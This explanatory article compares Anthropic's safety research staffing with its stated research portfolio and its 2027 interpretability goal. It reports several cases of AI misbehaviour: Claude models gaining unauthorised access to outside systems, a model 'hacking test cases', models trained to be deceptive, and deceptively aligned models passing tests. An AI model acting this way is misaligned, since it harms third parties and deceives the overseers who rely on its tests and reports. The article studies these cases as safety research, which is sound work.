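# Anthropic's Safety Research Staffing Compared with Its Stated Research Portfolio

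## Anthropic's research teams and how a safety share is measured

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and operate software). It was founded in 2021 and is led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

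Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason for the company's existence. It also lays out a portfolio of such research, and in 2025 Dario Amodei set a target date for one part of it. Determining whether the staff doing this work grew at the same rate as the rest of the company requires first knowing what the teams do and then deciding which of them count as safety teams.

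### Alignment, interpretability and red-teaming

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with a chess analogy. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People are in the novice's position when they check a model that is more competent than they are.

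Training shapes a language model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Engineers can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability research looks for the reasons by examining the computations inside the model. In a 2023 document, Anthropic likens the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, to reverse engineering an unknown and possibly unsafe computer program, and hopes to one day do something like a code review. Part of the appeal is that a model might behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, and detecting this would require evidence from inside the model because its outputs would look the same either way.

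Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or other models attack a system to find its failures before someone else does. The practice is older than language models, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of the red-teaming that cybersecurity firms already do.

### What the teams do

The Interpretability team tries to explain models' behaviour and to catch problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose written reasoning differs from what it is really doing. Its early work mapped mechanisms inside models. Anthropic says the team now increasingly applies its methods to real models, and in one project the team trained Claude to translate its own internal states, which are numbers, into readable text.

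The Alignment team works on evaluation and oversight as well as training. It tests whether models stay honest and harmless across many circumstances, and investigates the cases where they don't. The team's research page includes, for example, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. For training, researchers build methods and datasets to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and they work on its "persona", Anthropic's term for the character Claude shows as an assistant.

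The Frontier Red Team tests how much a model could do if someone really pushed it, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that, after a year of tests on four model releases, its models were approaching and sometimes exceeding undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in parts of biology, but remained below its thresholds for a substantially higher national security risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team has since had Claude scan the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether Claude could exploit them. The team also builds defences, including a vulnerability scanner for open-source software and an effort to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

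Safeguards deals with people who misuse Claude. Its staff write the usage policy, test new models against it before release, and suspend accounts. They also run classifiers, which are versions of Claude that monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, a much broader mix than a research team has. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the work of Safeguards staff who investigate real misuse cases. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, gives the team's focus as "present day and near future harms". The Alignment team looks further ahead, and Anthropic told applicants in a job advertisement to expect a focus on risks from powerful future systems.

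Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude and how it affects them. For one project the team invited users to describe their hopes and fears about AI, and nearly 81,000 took part. Anthropic uses the team's findings to shape Claude's behaviour, develop new tests and change its products, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. In March 2026 the company combined this team, the Frontier Red Team and its economists in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic kept its Public Policy organisation separate.

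### Two names with two meanings

In 2023 Anthropic sorted all its research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers everything that checks whether those methods worked. Anthropic's examples include mechanistic interpretability and red-teaming.

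The Alignment team is also called Alignment Science; Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for instance, uses that name for the team and its blog. The team is much narrower than the 2023 research category of the same name, because Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team are separate groups that it collaborates with. It also does some work outside the category, since training Claude's character would have fallen under alignment capabilities in 2023. A staffing figure for the team therefore can't be used as an estimate for the category.

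The term "red team" causes similar trouble. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing group, which red-teams the company's alignment methods to show how they could fail. The group grew out of an experiment in which researchers trained models to deceive and found that safety training did not remove the deception. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) presents the group's work alongside an internal review requirement in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders confuse the two teams. When someone asked about the difference in the forum exchange *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing*, a commenter answered that the Frontier Red Team elicits capabilities, while Alignment Stress-Testing attacks alignment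 techniques.

The two groups' results also mean different things. A well-aligned model could still alarm the Frontier Red Team by writing a working cyberattack on request in a test. Stress-testers might find that a training method doesn't work by studying a model too weak to hurt anyone. Stress-testers should be counted with alignment.

(The 2023 document has yet another usage. It compares alignment science as a whole to a red team and alignment capabilities to a blue team, the defenders, and then lists *automated* red-teaming under alignment capabilities, because the attacks it generates become training material.)

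### The share and how it changes

Let *S* be the number of people doing safety work and *N* a stated total, such as all staff. The safety share is *S/N*. Between an earlier date 1 and a later date 2, it changes by this factor:

(S₂/N₂) ÷ (S₁/N₁) = (S₂/S₁) ÷ (N₂/N₁)

The safety share changes by a factor equal to the growth of safety staff divided by the growth of total staff, so it stays constant only if both grow at the same rate. If a team triples while the company grows tenfold, the team keeps 30% of its former share. For example, a team that grows from 20 people in a company of 100 to 60 in a company of 1,000 falls from 20% of staff to 6%, even though its members would see it growing fast.

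The safety share can also be measured among new hires. The invented company above hired 900 people and assigned 40 of them, about 4%, to the team. The team needed 180 of them to keep its share at 20%. To keep its safety share constant, a company has to assign that same share of each year's new staff to safety work.

If a source misses a quarter of the safety staff at both dates, the proportional change in the safety share is still correct because the error cancels out. Mismatched dates do distort the result. In a company that doubles every year, dividing a team's size in January by the company's headcount the following January halves the share. Reorganisations also distort it, since moving a group into or out of a team changes *S* even though everyone keeps doing the same job.

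### Narrow, middle and broad counts

The narrow count includes interpretability and alignment, the two groups whose focus on safety is hardest to dispute. The middle count adds the Frontier Red Team. Of the three counts, it most closely matches what Anthropic meant by "alignment science" in 2023, because that category included red-teaming. The broad count also adds safeguards, policy and safety training. Societal Impacts fits best in the broad count too, since Anthropic describes it as working closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams.

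Anthropic mostly describes its safety work in terms that support a broad count. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* (2023) names six teams behind the company's research on risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* page lists safety research areas including interpretability, training on human feedback, and policy and societal impacts analysis. A broad count has no natural limit. Anthropic (2026) calls the whole company "an AI safety and research company" on the web page announcing its share registration, and a count that took this phrase literally would always put the safety share near 100%.

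The broad count also includes work that many readers would not call safety. The brief of Anthropic's Public Policy organisation covers model safety and transparency, but also export controls, infrastructure investment and protecting households from higher energy bills. Other groups, such as the Safeguards Research Team, fall on the boundary between the narrow and broad counts. That team works on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and on monitoring models for both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic announced it on the Alignment Science blog, but its closest partner is the Safeguards organisation. Either count is a reasonable place for it, as long as the choice is the same at both dates.

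The choice can reverse the answer. The figures below belong to an invented company and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 100 | 1,000 |
| Interpretability and alignment | 20 | 60 |
| Frontier red-teaming | 2 | 20 |
| Safeguards and policy | 6 | 120 |
| Safety training | 2 | 100 |
| **Narrow share** | 20% | 6% |
| **Middle share** | 22% | 8% |
| **Broad share** | 30% | 30% |

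A spokesperson for this company could say that safety had kept pace, a critic could say that it had lost more than two thirds of its share, and both would be right under their own definitions of *S*. Quoting percentages would not settle their disagreement.

### Which total to divide by

*N* could reasonably count all staff, technical staff or research staff. Counting all staff suits anyone judging what kind of company Anthropic has become. However, a business with many more customers needs many more salespeople, lawyers and support engineers, and hiring them lowers the safety share without taking anyone away from safety research.

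Dividing by research staff removes that effect. If *R* is the number of researchers, then

S/N = (S/R) × (R/N)

so the share of all staff is safety's share of research multiplied by research's share of the company. (This works cleanly for the narrow and middle counts, whose members are mostly researchers. Lawyers and policy specialists in a broad count are not part of *R* at all.) Imagine that safety keeps a steady 40% of researchers while researchers shrink from half the company to a fifth. Safety's share of all staff then drops from 20% to 8%, though the balance between safety and capabilities research has not moved. For a comparison with a *research* portfolio, *S/R* is the better measure. It is also the harder one to get, because it needs a count of researchers as well as a headcount.

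Technical staff is an awkward compromise between them. It excludes sales and finance but includes the engineers who keep the product running. The label also covers such varied roles that it is a poor guide to how to classify someone's work. In the 2023 document on risk research, Anthropic describes the person starting a then-new red-teaming group as a Member of Technical Staff and a former UK government official.

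### When safety work is also product work

Safety training is the hardest work to classify, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score well. This can teach the model to refuse to help build a weapon, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. It can also make the model easier to sell by teaching it to write a clear email, perhaps in the same training run and with the same engineers.

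People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether developing RLHF was safety research. Anthropic argued that it was, because later methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Better-behaved models can also help with alignment research. If alignment work makes models more valuable, other developers have a commercial reason to do it.

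These are decent arguments for classing the invention of RLHF as safety research, but weaker ones for counting everyone who now applies it. A company selling an AI assistant would need people to train it in good behaviour even if the company had no interest in catastrophic risk, and it would need more of them as the product grew. Anthropic acknowledges in its document that such techniques are often economically valuable. If *S* includes these people, the safety share will partly reflect the size of the product.

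In the invented company, safety training grew from 2 people to 100. The broad share held at 30% when it included them but fell from 28% to 20% when it didn't. Counting each of them as half a full-time equivalent (one person's full-time work) gives a fall from 29% to 25%. This is perhaps the fairest method, but the half is a guess, and a real figure would require knowing how people spend their time.

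Even the narrow count that someone at Anthropic gives for "alignment" may include people who mainly work on making Claude a better product. Anthropic has advertised for researchers to join its Alignment Finetuning team and train models that show "better moral reasoning, improved honesty, and good character", and the Alignment team's research page lists training among its work.

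## The 2023 research portfolio and the scenarios it was meant to cover

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic said its researchers found it hard to predict how AI systems would behave even in the near future, and harder still to predict whether more advanced ones would be safe. The company therefore planned research for a range of possible levels of alignment difficulty instead of assuming one, and called this a "portfolio approach".

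### Three scenarios

In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely good enough, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The main remaining risks are larger versions of today's problems, such as toxic output and deliberate misuse, along with the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic acknowledged that its work would matter much less in this case. The work would speed up beneficial uses, and the company might move some of its effort to helping policymakers.

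In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful models and spread those methods. At the "medium-easy" end of this range, researchers can make a lot of progress by repeatedly improving techniques like Constitutional AI. At the "medium-hard" end, mechanistic interpretability seems the most promising approach. A company could hire plenty of people for the research suited to one end and still be badly prepared for the other.

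In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system that is broadly smarter than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent disaster, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act to stop the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might halt AI progress while it works on safety.

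The worst scenarios may look just like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

Anthropic also explained how the value of its research would depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, the training methods it calls alignment capabilities may matter most. The harder alignment is, the more the company depends on alignment science to find flaws in those methods. If alignment is nearly impossible, it needs alignment science to make the case for stopping AI development.

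### The six research directions

Scalable oversight, second in Anthropic's list after mechanistic interpretability, deals with a shortage of good human feedback. People may lack the expertise to judge a model's answer, the model may fool them, or they may be able to judge one answer carefully but not a million. Anthropic proposes having AI systems partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them, so that a small amount of high-quality human judgment has a large effect. Constitutional AI is an early example. Another is debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them.

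Process-oriented learning rewards a model for how it works rather than for its results. A model that learns only from results will use any strategy that gets them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), writing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", meaning it found ways to pass programming tests without properly solving the problem. Under process-oriented training, the model would earn its reward for steps that a human expert could follow and approve. Anthropic hoped this would also discourage deception and the pursuit of resources, because people would mark down any such steps they saw.

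Research on generalization is about how training produces a model's behaviour. A model that plays the part of a deceptive AI might be repeating a passage from its training data almost word for word, or deception might have become part of its general concept of an AI assistant. The second would be much more worrying. Anthropic was developing ways to trace outputs back to the training data, which would help researchers tell the two cases apart.

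Researchers test for dangerous failure modes by deliberately training traits such as deception into small models that are too weak to do much harm. They can then study the trait in isolation and measure how it changes with model size, ideally well enough to predict when it will appear in larger models. The deception experiment that led to Hubinger's stress-testing group used this approach.

Societal impacts research measures bias, possible misuse and economic effects, and informs Anthropic's policy work.

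The table below matches these directions to the scenarios. Anthropic didn't publish such a table, so this one draws on *Core views* and on an Anthropic staff member's comments in the company's 2023 forum thread about it. Some cells, including the whole societal impacts row, are inferences from the scenarios' definitions. Bold marks where each direction seems to matter most.

| Direction | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
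| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Confirms that models are safe | **Best bet in medium-hard cases** | **Could expose a model that is playing along** |
| Scalable oversight | Refines methods that already work | **Extends supervision to models that people can't check alone** | Its failure would be evidence |
| Process-oriented learning | Adds little | **Keeps a capable model's steps understandable** | Its failure would be evidence |
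| Understanding generalization | Adds little | Helps explain where bad behaviour comes from | **Could help recognise a deceptive model** |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Adds little | Gives early warning | **Supplies evidence for the alarm** |
| Societal impacts | **Addresses the main remaining risks** | Reduces nearer-term harms | Informs policymakers |

### The argument for betting on interpretability

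Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". It argued that if scalable oversight and process-oriented learning succeeded, its models would behave well even on very hard tests, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to reveal bad intentions. But both a safe model and a sufficiently capable model that was only pretending to be safe, which researchers call deceptively aligned, would pass these tests. Success could therefore mean that Anthropic was in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic.

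Probability theory shows why more testing might not help. The odds that a model is deceptive, after it passes a test, are

odds before the test × P(pass | deceptive) ÷ P(pass | safe)

If both kinds of model nearly always pass, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A harder test makes no difference if a deceptive model can pass it too.

Evidence from inside a model could change estimates of whether it is deceptive, even if the method were unreliable. In an invented example, an interpretability tool flags 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be deceptive would raise that to about 86% if the tool flagged it and lower it to about 31% if it didn't. Anthropic claimed only that telling the two cases apart looked nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability".

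The argument depends on deceptive models being good at passing tests, and Anthropic's other research partly relies on some of them being bad at it. The Anthropic staff member in the forum thread suggested that models may try to deceive people before they can do it well, so researchers might catch smaller models, or large ones early in training. Later results support this. In November 2025, Hubinger adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from an internal Anthropic document. He noted in it that the misaligned models found so far had been easy to detect, because they wrote out their bad reasoning in plain text and misbehaved in staged scenarios.

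Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. A more capable model can pretend better during an evaluation, but he sees no clear reason why it would get better at not *thinking* about the evaluation. This is a decent argument for inspecting a model's thoughts, but it supports interpretability mainly as preparation for future models.

One commenter in Anthropic's thread doubted that interpretability could ever give a strong guarantee of safety. The commenter argued that a model is a complex system that can fail in unexpected ways after release, so it would have to be inspected during use as well as at the end of training. This is a good objection to Anthropic's hope of "strong guarantees", but a weaker objection to the argument about deception, which only requires interpretability to reveal something that tests miss.

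The bet was risky because the research might fail. Networks seem to pack more concepts into their neurons than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition, and this makes them hard to read. On the encouraging side, some of Anthropic's staff had earlier found understandable circuits in vision models. The team had since extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism behind much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The staff member in the thread warned that the work might well not succeed "in time to matter". (Amodei didn't attach a date to it until 2025.)

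Successful interpretability research could also help make models more capable. Another commenter pointed out that Stanford researchers had credited interpretability findings with helping to inspire Hyena, a more efficient alternative to the standard language model design. Anthropic replied that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release separately. A count of its publications could therefore miss some safety work.

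### A portfolio without weights

Anthropic gave no probabilities for its scenarios, no budget shares for its six research directions and no staffing targets. It also didn't clearly rank the directions. It called interpretability the best bet in medium-hard cases, but wrote that scalable oversight "may be the most promising approach" for training safe systems beyond human ability. It said much the same about process-oriented learning for systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

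A reader of the forum thread asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. The staff member declined to give an official distribution, but said that opinions inside the company averaged out to a roughly uniform one, with little evidence so far to change it. Individual views ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. The staff member gave a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario as an illustration and called it "absolutely terrifying".

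Although the scenarios were given equal probabilities, Anthropic's research was then "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios", according to this staff member. One reason was efficiency. In a fairly easy world, some extra work might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%, which is a large gain from research that people already know how to do. Researchers also learn from trying the obvious methods first and seeing where they fail. In some pessimistic scenarios, easy techniques appear to work and then fail subtly, so researchers have to build those techniques before they can study the failures.

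These reasons are sensible, although the efficiency argument could justify postponing the hard problems forever. The staff member did predict that more projects would target the pessimistic scenarios as work on the easier ones progressed. This is the most useful statement from 2023 for judging later staffing, because it gives an expected direction of change. But it is one person's forum comment, with no number or date.

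Anthropic staff have since estimated some risks. Hubinger said at the start of 2024 that he saw a 20–25% chance of catastrophic problems from training models heavily on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Co-founder Benjamin Mann put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI between 0 and 10% in a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*. They were answering different questions, so their estimates can't serve as the missing weights.

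Policy work is also missing from the six directions. Jack Clark, who led the policy team, said in the thread that the document was already long and he couldn't find an elegant way to include policy. His team was briefing officials on how AI systems improve with scale, and he regularly broke Claude in demonstrations to show its safety problems. In one, he got it to play along with a question about making rabies airborne. The omission is odd because Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario is to persuade the world's institutions to act, and policy staff would presumably do much of that work. A staffing comparison that strictly follows the 2023 list would leave them out.

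Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, raises a larger omission. He objects that Anthropic never discusses incentives, even though its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up. This matters because the portfolio has no weights, and a company without a target for safety staff has no written commitment to counter the commercial pressure to hire other people.

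### What could count as a departure

A fall in the share of staff working on safety would not by itself contradict anything Anthropic wrote in 2023. The closest it came to a promise about relative growth was its goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which means speeding it up relative to work on capabilities. If the number of capabilities researchers grew much faster than the number of safety researchers, Anthropic would need to explain how that fit the goal. It could still answer that the goal concerned research progress, which doesn't depend only on headcount. Leike reports that, in an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

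Leaving a direction unstaffed would be a clearer departure, because the portfolio can't cover a scenario if nobody does the work meant for it. The direction to check is process-oriented learning, which is missing from Hubinger's 2025 list of research needed for the hard parts of alignment. The list includes interpretability, scalable oversight, generalization and "model organisms", his term for models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. Reinforcement learning has also become much more important in training, and Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes on long tasks. Rewarding outcomes in this way is close to the opposite of what Anthropic recommended in 2023.

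This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one researcher's list, not a staffing record, and people may be doing similar work under another name. Anthropic also warned that it had "little attachment" to its plans and would change direction if other work looked more promising. Dropping process-oriented learning would fit the 2023 approach only if Anthropic stated its reason.

Anthropic could also depart from its stated portfolio by failing to move people when the evidence changes. It wrote that it expected its resource allocation to "rapidly adjust" as it learned which scenario it was in. Checking whether it did so requires knowing what the evidence showed, and Anthropic's own researchers interpreted it differently.

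In July 2025, Mann thought the evidence counted against both the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios. Alignment techniques seemed to be working, but laboratory experiments had produced models that appeared aligned while pursuing a hidden motive. In November, Hubinger agreed that current models were mostly well aligned, but argued that there was little evidence to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme, a level on his colleague Chris Olah's difficulty scale. By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, because fairly simple changes to training had sharply reduced misbehaviour during 2025. He still considered the alignment of superhuman models unsolved. Scalable oversight research had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though researchers had focused on them for much of the year.

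All three views fit the intermediate scenario, but they suggest different staffing. Leike's evidence favours the medium-easy end, where improving training methods is useful, while Hubinger's argument favours the medium-hard end and therefore interpretability work. A modest shift of staff in either direction would be defensible. Shrinking both kinds of work would be much harder to justify, since on all three views the problem is neither solved nor hopeless.

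### The missing trigger in the pessimistic case

Critics noticed in 2023 that Anthropic had said what it would do in a pessimistic scenario but not what would convince it that it was in one. One commenter in Anthropic's thread complained that the company seemed to favour building larger models in every scenario. The commenter said that even if alignment were nearly impossible, Anthropic would build them to sound the alarm, with no binding commitments and little explanation of how the alarm would work. The commenter argued that spreading belief evenly over the scenarios made this worse, because Anthropic could answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario. The commenter preferred to stop scaling and study how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026 another reader called this a missed opportunity and thought such work had since become much harder.

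A second critic wanted to reverse the burden of proof and halt development unless the scenario was obviously, or almost obviously, optimistic. Anthropic partly takes this position in its own rule about assuming the worst. But it never defined the "sufficient evidence" that would let it stop applying the rule, or said who would judge that evidence.

The staff member in the thread answered that the first task was to recognise a pessimistic scenario, and described ways to try. Researchers could look for hints of deception in the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, before it acts on them. They could also deliberately supervise weak models poorly, see whether misalignment develops, and measure how this changes with the models' ability and the quality of supervision. These research plans cover how Anthropic would search for evidence, but not what it would do with a given result.

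*Core views* said Anthropic would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and would let an outside organisation evaluate both the models' capabilities and their safety. Anthropic later adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose levels Mann described in terms of potential harm, from a small risk up to possible extinction. Its triggers therefore depend largely on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Whether a scenario is pessimistic depends on whether alignment methods can work at all, and a model could cross every capability threshold without settling that question.

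In Anthropic's defence, no single experiment could prove alignment impossible, and a precise trigger written in 2023 might have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic could still have named who would decide and what kinds of results they would review. Amodei came closer to stating a condition in a July 2025 podcast, where he said he would advocate slowing down a lot if models advanced by a few years while alignment techniques stayed the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) did call for slower capability gains, but on the grounds that risk prevention needed time to keep up. That argument assumes risk prevention can keep up if given the time.

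## The 2025 goal for interpretability and later published plans

The 2023 portfolio had no deadlines. In April 2025, Dario Amodei set one for interpretability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought researchers now had a real chance of understanding how AI models work before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, but only if the research sped up.

### The race between interpretability and capability

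Amodei began by arguing that developers know so little about their own models that they can neither prove nor rule out that training has made a model tend to deceive people or seek power. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find convincing and others laughable. Amodei sympathised with both reactions. This lack of understanding also makes misuse harder to prevent, since developers can only discover jailbreaks by trial and error, and it keeps AI out of work such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

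AI was improving quickly, and Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He described a race between interpretability research and AI progress, but thought even partial success would help because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

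His long-run aim was a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Like doctors using MRI, developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, change the training to treat it, then scan again. In a footnote, he wrote that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. Even using it repeatedly to adjust training leaks some information, so he recommended treating it like a hidden exam.

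Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years (2030–2035). At the time, researchers had found over 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that match concepts a person can recognise, in the medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so researchers had found perhaps 3% of them.

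He then wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and that its goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is years earlier than the date he was willing to bet on for the brain scan, although the two goals sound similar. Perhaps he thought detection would be easier than diagnosis, since a tool can detect a problem without locating it. Or perhaps 2027 was a stretch target. He didn't explain, and the answer matters for judging the result because companies often miss stretch targets.

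### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

The essay gives no headcount, budget or amount of computing power for interpretability. Nothing around the phrase "doubling down" suggests that Amodei meant the team would double in size. He said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, would try to use interpretability commercially, and had openings for research scientists and engineers on the team. A month earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he had described funding an interpretability team for years without commercial value. These statements are decent evidence of commitment, but they don't show how large the team was.

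He asked much more of others. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and half-jokingly warned them that Anthropic would otherwise gain a commercial advantage. He also wanted more academics and independent researchers, especially neuroscientists, to join the field. He thought governments should make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but shouldn't require such tests yet, because nobody knew what the law should ask for. He also favoured export controls on chips, which he thought could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

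The goal is about interpretability in general, so a breakthrough at Google DeepMind could meet it without Anthropic hiring anyone. The phrase "doubling down" is more relevant to staffing, because it suggests that the interpretability team should have grown at least as fast as the rest of the company after April 2025.

### What the wording would have to mean

Checking whether the goal has been met requires dividing the number of problems detected by the number that exist. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, since interpretability is supposed to provide the full list.

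Researchers would need to agree in advance on a list of what counts as "model problems". Deception, power-seeking, jailbreak weaknesses and gaps in ability, all named in the brain-scan passage, are a reasonable start. The list should probably leave out ordinary factual mistakes, which would otherwise far outnumber everything else.

"Most" presumably means more than half, so a tool could meet the goal by finding nine harmless quirks while missing the one disposition to deceive. Requiring it to find more than half of the problems in every category would prevent this.

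"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses. Suppose researchers check a model for 200 possible problems, 10 of which it has. Their tool catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so about half its alarms will be wrong even though both error rates seem low. Reliability should also mean that different researchers get similar results, and that the tool works on the newest models.

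It is also unclear how much of the detection must come from interpretability. Amodei described an experiment in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But if a team can also talk to the model, its success doesn't show that the tools were necessary.

"By 2027" most naturally means before 1 January 2027, which in early December 2026 is less than four weeks away. It could also mean by the end of 2027, almost thirteen months away. The earlier date fits the essay's argument better, because a tool that arrived at the end of 2027 might come after the powerful systems it was meant to inspect. Still, the later meaning is common enough that it would be unfair to declare the goal missed on 1 January 2027.

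### Three ways to check it

The most practical test would use planted flaws, because the people who plant them know how many there are. An outside group would train flaws from every category into some copies of a current model and leave other copies alone. One team of auditors would have only interpretability tools, and another would only be able to talk to the models. The goal would be met if the interpretability team found, say, 80% of the flaws and more than half in each category, while wrongly accusing no more than one clean copy in ten. (Amodei gave no thresholds, so these are only suggestions.)

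The test would need many flaws to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding 16 out of 20 would give a rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. That would support "most" but leave "reliably" in doubt. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

A record of real releases would avoid this second difficulty. For each model, let *I* be the number of serious problems that interpretability found before release, *O* the number that only other methods found before release, and *L* the number that came to light in the six months afterwards. The score is

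I ÷ (I + O + L)

If interpretability found 6 problems, other methods found 3 more and users later ran into another 3, the score would be 50%, just short of "most". The score would be too high if some problems stayed hidden for longer than six months, and calculating it requires the company to disclose what it finds. Nobody could score a model released in December 2026 until June 2027.

Researchers could also make sealed predictions by examining a model's internals and writing down how it would behave in situations it had never faced, before testing it in them. This comes closest to what Amodei has called the unique value of interpretability, which is working out what a model might do in situations nobody can test directly. It is a harder test than the 2027 goal requires, since a tool can detect a problem without predicting when it will appear.

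The release record fits the goal's purpose best, although the planted-flaw test is closest to its wording. A method that passed only the planted-flaw test might work only for problems researchers had already imagined.

### The safety roadmap

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 describes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets different departments to work together.

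Interpretability has no goal of its own in the public roadmap, though the unredacted version that employees and the board see might contain one. Interpretability appeared instead as part of an alignment goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic planned to meet this goal by 1 October. It would check its training data against the constitution and assess whether Claude's behaviour matched it. The assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". Anthropic would also validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models, which is close to the planted-flaw test but has no pass mark.

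On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. Checks on samples of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running them routinely. It had also used misaligned models to challenge its arguments that its models were aligned, but less than it had intended. This shortfall matters most for the 2027 goal, because tests on models with known flaws are the best available evidence of how many problems the methods miss.

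The table shows the roadmap's dated goals from the May and October versions.

| Goal | Area | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose policies for managing AI risks | Policy | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, in Anthropic's view |
| "Moonshot" security research | Security | September 2026 | Broadly achieved, in Anthropic's view |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 | **Retired** |
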